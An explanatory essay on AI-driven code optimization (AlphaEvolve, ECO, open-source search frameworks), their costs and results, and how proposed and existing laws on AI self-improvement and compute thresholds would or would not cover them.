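Google's *ECO* shows how much infrastructure regular deployment can involve. The system monitors Google's whole server fleet to find code that uses a lot of computing resources, searches it for known kinds of inefficiency and proposes changes. It then runs automated tests, uses a language model to review each change and keeps monitoring the code after deployment. Google has accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, covering over 25,000 lines, or about four lines each. Very few outsiders could find 6,400 places where such a small improvement would matter, even though most could write one.

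The public record doesn't yet show a surge in such improvements. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a note in August on whether discovery has sped up. *Q* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in finding security flaws and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic change for optimizations. The note covers only public discoveries, and companies have good reasons to keep useful ones private. Still, if $30 searches were routinely producing large savings in open-source software, we would expect to see signs of it.

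### Renting AlphaEvolve

An outsider can also rent AlphaEvolve itself, which, as InfoQ reports, any Google Cloud customer can now run on their own code.

Klarna's doubled training throughput is the most striking customer result. At 84 cents per candidate, the average in the game-playing search priced earlier, the queries for its nearly 6,000 candidates would have cost

6,000 × $0.84 ≈ $5,000

By the same estimate, Coolblue's 200 iterations would have cost about $170, and Old Dominion University's 500 candidates about $420. Google may charge customers more or less, and the estimate leaves out evaluation and engineers' time. For Klarna, evaluation could easily have been the larger expense, because its candidates changed how a model trains.

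Even so, the search could pay for itself quickly. Doubling the throughput of a pipeline that uses $10,000 of computing a year would save enough in one year to cover $5,000 of queries. Klarna calls the pipeline one of its largest, so it probably uses far more computing than that.

Klarna's result is the closest public parallel to Google's 1% saving in Gemini's training time. The percentage is much larger, though Klarna may have started from less polished code. Klarna made this improvement to its own AI training without owning a frontier model. But Gemini was part of the service it used, so we can't tell whether it could have managed without access to one.

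Almost any business could run a search as small as Coolblue's. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has the Frontier supercomputer, so it is an outsider only in the sense that it isn't an AI company.

### Open frameworks are common, open-weight models are rare

Most of these results used a proprietary model, even when the framework was open-source. The table lists the results with a known model and a specific gain.

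| Result | Model | Where the gain was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Expert load balancing, 5x | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite | timed code, simulated GPUs |
| Expert load balancing, 13x | GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro | timed code, simulated GPUs |
| Spot instances, one region | Gemini 3 Pro | simulator |
| Spot instances, several regions | GPT-5 | simulator |
| Table reordering | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | simulator |
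| Klarna's training pipeline | Gemini, through AlphaEvolve | Klarna's own system |
| TTT-Discover's kernel | gpt-oss-120b, open-weight | H100 accelerator |

Only one of the seven used an open-weight model, and that model needed extra training during the search. The only one measured on a company's own working system used Google's proprietary service.

The lack of open-weight results doesn't mean that open-weight models can't do this work. Researchers often choose a strong proprietary model because it is convenient and a run costs only a few dollars. Small, cheap models produced the first load balancer, so a frontier model wasn't essential there. In Tanveer's tests of LEVI, the open-weight Qwen3-30B did well as the only model on transaction scheduling, but not on GPU load balancing.

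Search has already improved open-weight models used in production. ADRS reports that Databricks used GEPA to optimize open-source models, which then outperformed Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 at a ninetieth of the cost. GEPA can do this by rewriting a model's prompts, without changing its parameters. The saving comes from replacing an expensive model with a cheap one, and it can be far larger than the gain from a faster kernel. But a company could use a proprietary model to write those prompts, so running an open-weight model in production doesn't prove that the search also used open models.

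## What does the evidence imply for rules on AI self-improvement?

Some proposed rules on AI self-improvement would apply to only a few companies. On December 7, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the share of computing power that leading AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he didn't name them.

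Other proposals go further. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). U.S. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

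Code evolution is relevant to this debate because *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and other works count it as an early form of self-improvement. A rule on five labs could cover nearly all important optimizations if only frontier companies can find them, but it could miss most of them if anyone can find them for $10.

### The case for regulating only frontier companies

The argument for a narrow rule has two premises and a conclusion:

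1. Important AI-discovered optimizations need frontier resources.
2. Only a few companies have those resources.
3. Rules on those companies would therefore cover the self-improvement that matters, so lawmakers could leave open-weight models and academic research alone.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has some of the most detailed proposals for such rules. One would require frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their computing to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. Another would bar them from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The group mainly worries that automated research could move too fast for people to keep control. It expects limits on US companies to slow Chinese companies too, since the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate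 and weaker algorithms to steal.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower restriction. It would cover only training runs that both exceed a computing threshold and are meant to produce AI that can automate machine-learning research, design chips or create potentially catastrophic technologies. A university running OpenEvolve with an existing model could continue.

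The case for a narrow rule doesn't depend on the first premise. If a student finds a faster kernel on a laptop, it speeds up frontier AI only when a company that trains frontier models adopts it, and a rule on those companies can still apply at that point. They have a deployment base that outsiders lack, which matters even if the search took little compute.

Frontier models can also be much better at optimization. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. The task resembles code evolution, since people set the goal and the model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. But a skilled person can reach 4x in four to eight hours, so the starting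 code had a lot of room for improvement.

### The case that such rules would miss too much

The opposing argument is that the method is public and many searches cost little to run, so people the rules don't cover can also make AI development more efficient. The published versions of this argument are about algorithmic progress in general, most of which comes from human researchers.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides the most direct evidence. He cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing developers had used to create each one. A cap of eight H100 accelerators could still have allowed half of them. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost about $11,500 a month, which many university groups could afford.

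People made those innovations, but a language model could presumably test similar ideas on similar hardware. The other half would have exceeded the cap, though, and Barnett finds that the requirements of the resource-intensive innovations double every year. Half of the innovations may also account for more or less than half of the progress.

*The Closing Window* (2026) explains why such progress would weaken rules based on computing power. It cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take a tenth as many after

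- ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years at the slow rate
- ln 10 / ln 60 ≈ 0.56 years, or about 7 months, at the fast rate

Regulators would have to keep lowering their threshold, and eventually a developer could train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came near the frontier despite limited hardware. It also discusses monitoring algorithmic research directly, but warns of large political and practical obstacles.

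The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of optimization. An algorithmic improvement that lets a model learn as much from fewer operations helps anyone who copies it, including a small developer below the threshold. AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini saves Google time by making the same operations run faster on particular chips, but neither it nor Google's scheduling rule reduces the number of operations that a dangerous model needs. These results are therefore weak evidence that code evolution is already making thresholds less effective, although the same method could be used to improve learning algorithms.

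### Halving training time takes 69 gains of 1%

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a single gain. If each further gain removes 1% of the time that remains, and none of them overlap, the number needed to halve training time is the *n* for which

0.99ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

Speeding up the same kernel couldn't produce all the savings, because it originally took up only about 5% of training time. Engineers would have to find the rest in many other parts of the system.

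The 1% gain from AlphaEvolve's kernel also looks small compared with general algorithmic progress. At the rates in *The Closing Window*, the computing needed for a given capability falls by 1% every 3.3 days at the slow end and in less than a day at the fast end, so the gain was worth roughly one to three days of ordinary progress.

### When gains become a loop

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement speeds up the search for the next, so even 69 gains wouldn't qualify if each was as hard to find as the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with four quantities: how much a better AI could speed up research, how much of that speedup survives the whole development process, how fast new improvements get harder to find, and how long a gain takes to feed back into research.

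A simple calculation shows how much these matter. Suppose the first 1% gain takes a month to find, and ignore the delay before it feeds back:

| Effect on the time needed to find the next gain | Time to find 69 gains |
|---|---|
| no effect | 69 months |
| 0.1% shorter | 67 months |
| 1% shorter | 50 months |
| 1% shorter, but each gain is 2% harder to find | 98 months |

If each search were 1% shorter than the last, even an endless series of searches would take only 100 months in total. This is the mathematical idea behind an intelligence explosion. But if difficulty rises faster than the gains speed up research, as in the last row, progress slows.

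AlphaEvolve's infrastructure results are probably closest to the first two rows, because a faster kernel speeds up the next search only if Google uses the time it saves to train a better model. People also control several steps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that humans decide which of AlphaEvolve's algorithms to deploy.

*ReSI* (2026) cites surveys that usefully distinguish bounded refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it. AlphaEvolve mostly does bounded refinement, since people write its evaluators.

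AI research as a whole may be closer to a self-improvement loop than code evolution is. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, but says recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found conflicting evidence on whether this work has sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

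Limited computing power could also prevent a loop from speeding up without limit. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, some experts expect AI systems to keep finding better algorithms for building smarter AI, while others think rising difficulty or a shortage of computing power will stop them. CompoundingKernel's search gives the second view some support, because it was limited by how fast it could get reliable measurements on accelerators, and better software doesn't produce more accelerators.

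### What current thresholds measure

Existing laws mostly decide which companies to cover by how much computing they used to train a model and how much revenue they have:

| Law | Training computation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | extra duties above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | same definition as California's | extra duties from $500 million a year |
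| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest rules | not part of the test |

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's total includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other modifications. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York borrowed California's categories. Both laws cover developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally place a model in this tier if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

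Lawmakers chose to focus on the largest companies. Amendments to California's SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced a computing test for large developers with a revenue test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. It also says that no current model reaches the computing threshold, which would leave no company covered, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

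#### How code evolution counts

AlphaEvolve, the $10 search for a load balancer and most other searches in open frameworks only query an existing model, so they add no training computation. A company like Klarna can double the throughput of its training pipeline with such a search and stay outside both state laws, whatever its revenue, as long as it hasn't trained a frontier model.

A search that keeps training the model does add some. A TTT-Discover run trained gpt-oss-120b on 25,600 programs. As a rough estimate, assume that each program had the maximum of about 16,000 tokens and use the common rule of six operations per parameter per token:

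6 × 120 billion × 25,600 × 16,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

This estimate is probably too high, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Even so, it is less than 1/300,000 of California's threshold.

Further training can also make someone legally responsible for another company's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, this generally happens when the new training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't estimate the original figure, the lowest fallback threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The TTT-Discover run would use less than 1% of that.

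Optimizations found by code evolution can also leave the number of operations, which these laws measure, unchanged. AlphaEvolve's kernel does this, so Google could halve its training time with 69 such gains without changing that number.

Google counts as a frontier company because it trained Gemini, not because it used AlphaEvolve. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and these requirements don't limit how companies optimize their code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn that rules tied to public release also miss the risks of models that companies use internally for research. The EU definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market.

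A spending threshold would have similar limits. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), the federal FRONTIER Act places companies in its large tier if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures. These criteria identify companies able to train large models, but a $500 search adds almost nothing to a company's expenditures.

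### Where a rule could apply

A law aimed at code evolution itself could regulate the model provider, the cloud company that rents out the hardware, the publication of results, or the company that uses the optimization.

| Point of regulation | What it could cover | What it would miss | Cost to ordinary engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | searches through its service | searches with downloaded models | high |
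| Cloud provider | searches on many rented chips | small searches and private hardware | high if the threshold is low |
| Publication | copying by others | secret use by the discoverer | high for open-source projects |
| Frontier company using the result | any optimization in its training, whoever found it | developers below the threshold | low for most engineers |

**Model providers** could look for the repeated rewriting and scoring that mark a search. But a typical run makes only 134 calls, and SpecEvo needed about 12 calls to its strong model. A request to speed up matrix multiplication also looks much the same whether the code is for a video game or for training a language model. Providers would have to question many engineers about harmless work, while anyone who wanted to avoid questions could download an open-weight model.

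**Cloud providers** can see how many chips a customer rents more easily than what the customer uses them for. The search for faster homomorphic encryption used 100 TPUs for a day, or 2,400 chip-hours. A limit low enough to catch it would also catch a lot of ordinary machine learning. SkyPilot's agents sped up llama.cpp with four machines in about three hours, which is too little computing for any workable limit to catch. Cloud providers are better placed to report very large training runs, which stand out.

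Limits on publication could slow the spread of a discovery such as the scheduling rule. They wouldn't restrain the company that found it first, and would prolong its advantage over everyone else. They would also burden open-source developers, who routinely publish performance improvements. Frameworks such as OpenEvolve are already public, so a new limit couldn't make the method secret again.

A rule on **frontier companies** would affect the fewest ordinary engineers, but its design still matters a lot. The Becker bill would cap the share of computing that a company spends on self-improvement, but that share is a poor measure of code evolution. If a company had a million machines and each search used 100,000 machine-hours, which is a very large amount, a thousand searches would use only about 1.1% of its yearly capacity. The cap could limit large training experiments, but the company could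 probably keep searching for better kernels as before.

The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month delay on using new models, which would affect these searches more. In Anthropic's test, models released eleven months apart achieved speedups of 3x and 52x. More attempts with an older model could sometimes make up for part of that gap.

Under the delay, auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. Google's scheduling rule frees capacity across its whole fleet of machines, some of which train AI while others run unrelated services. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such judgments with practice. If auditors treated every optimization of shared infrastructure as AI research, engineers working on databases or video would lose access to the best tools too.

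Requiring approval for each change would be slow. Google has accepted more than 6,400 small changes from its ECO system, and reviewing them at one hour each would take an engineer more than three years. Exempting small changes would reduce that work. But if the exemption covered any gain under 2%, a company could halve its training time with 69 exempt gains of 1% each. Regulators would learn more from a regular report on how much cheaper training had become in total.

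In the comprehension audits proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, independent auditors would choose a sample of a company's research contributions, which can include system optimizations, and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't explain a contribution, work on it would stop until they could. Google's engineers would have little trouble explaining the scheduling rule, which has four terms, but the low-level FlashAttention code would be harder to explain.

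These audits also nearly meet the criteria of the Institute for Progress, which wants rules to target serious and irreversible harms and to impose little burden if the feared acceleration doesn't happen. Auditing a sample of important contributions at a few companies would leave most performance engineering unaffected.

Even a well-designed rule on frontier companies doesn't cover a developer that stays below the threshold. If the computing needed for dangerous capabilities keeps falling, lawmakers will have to lower the threshold, and each reduction will bring more universities and small companies under rules written for five labs.
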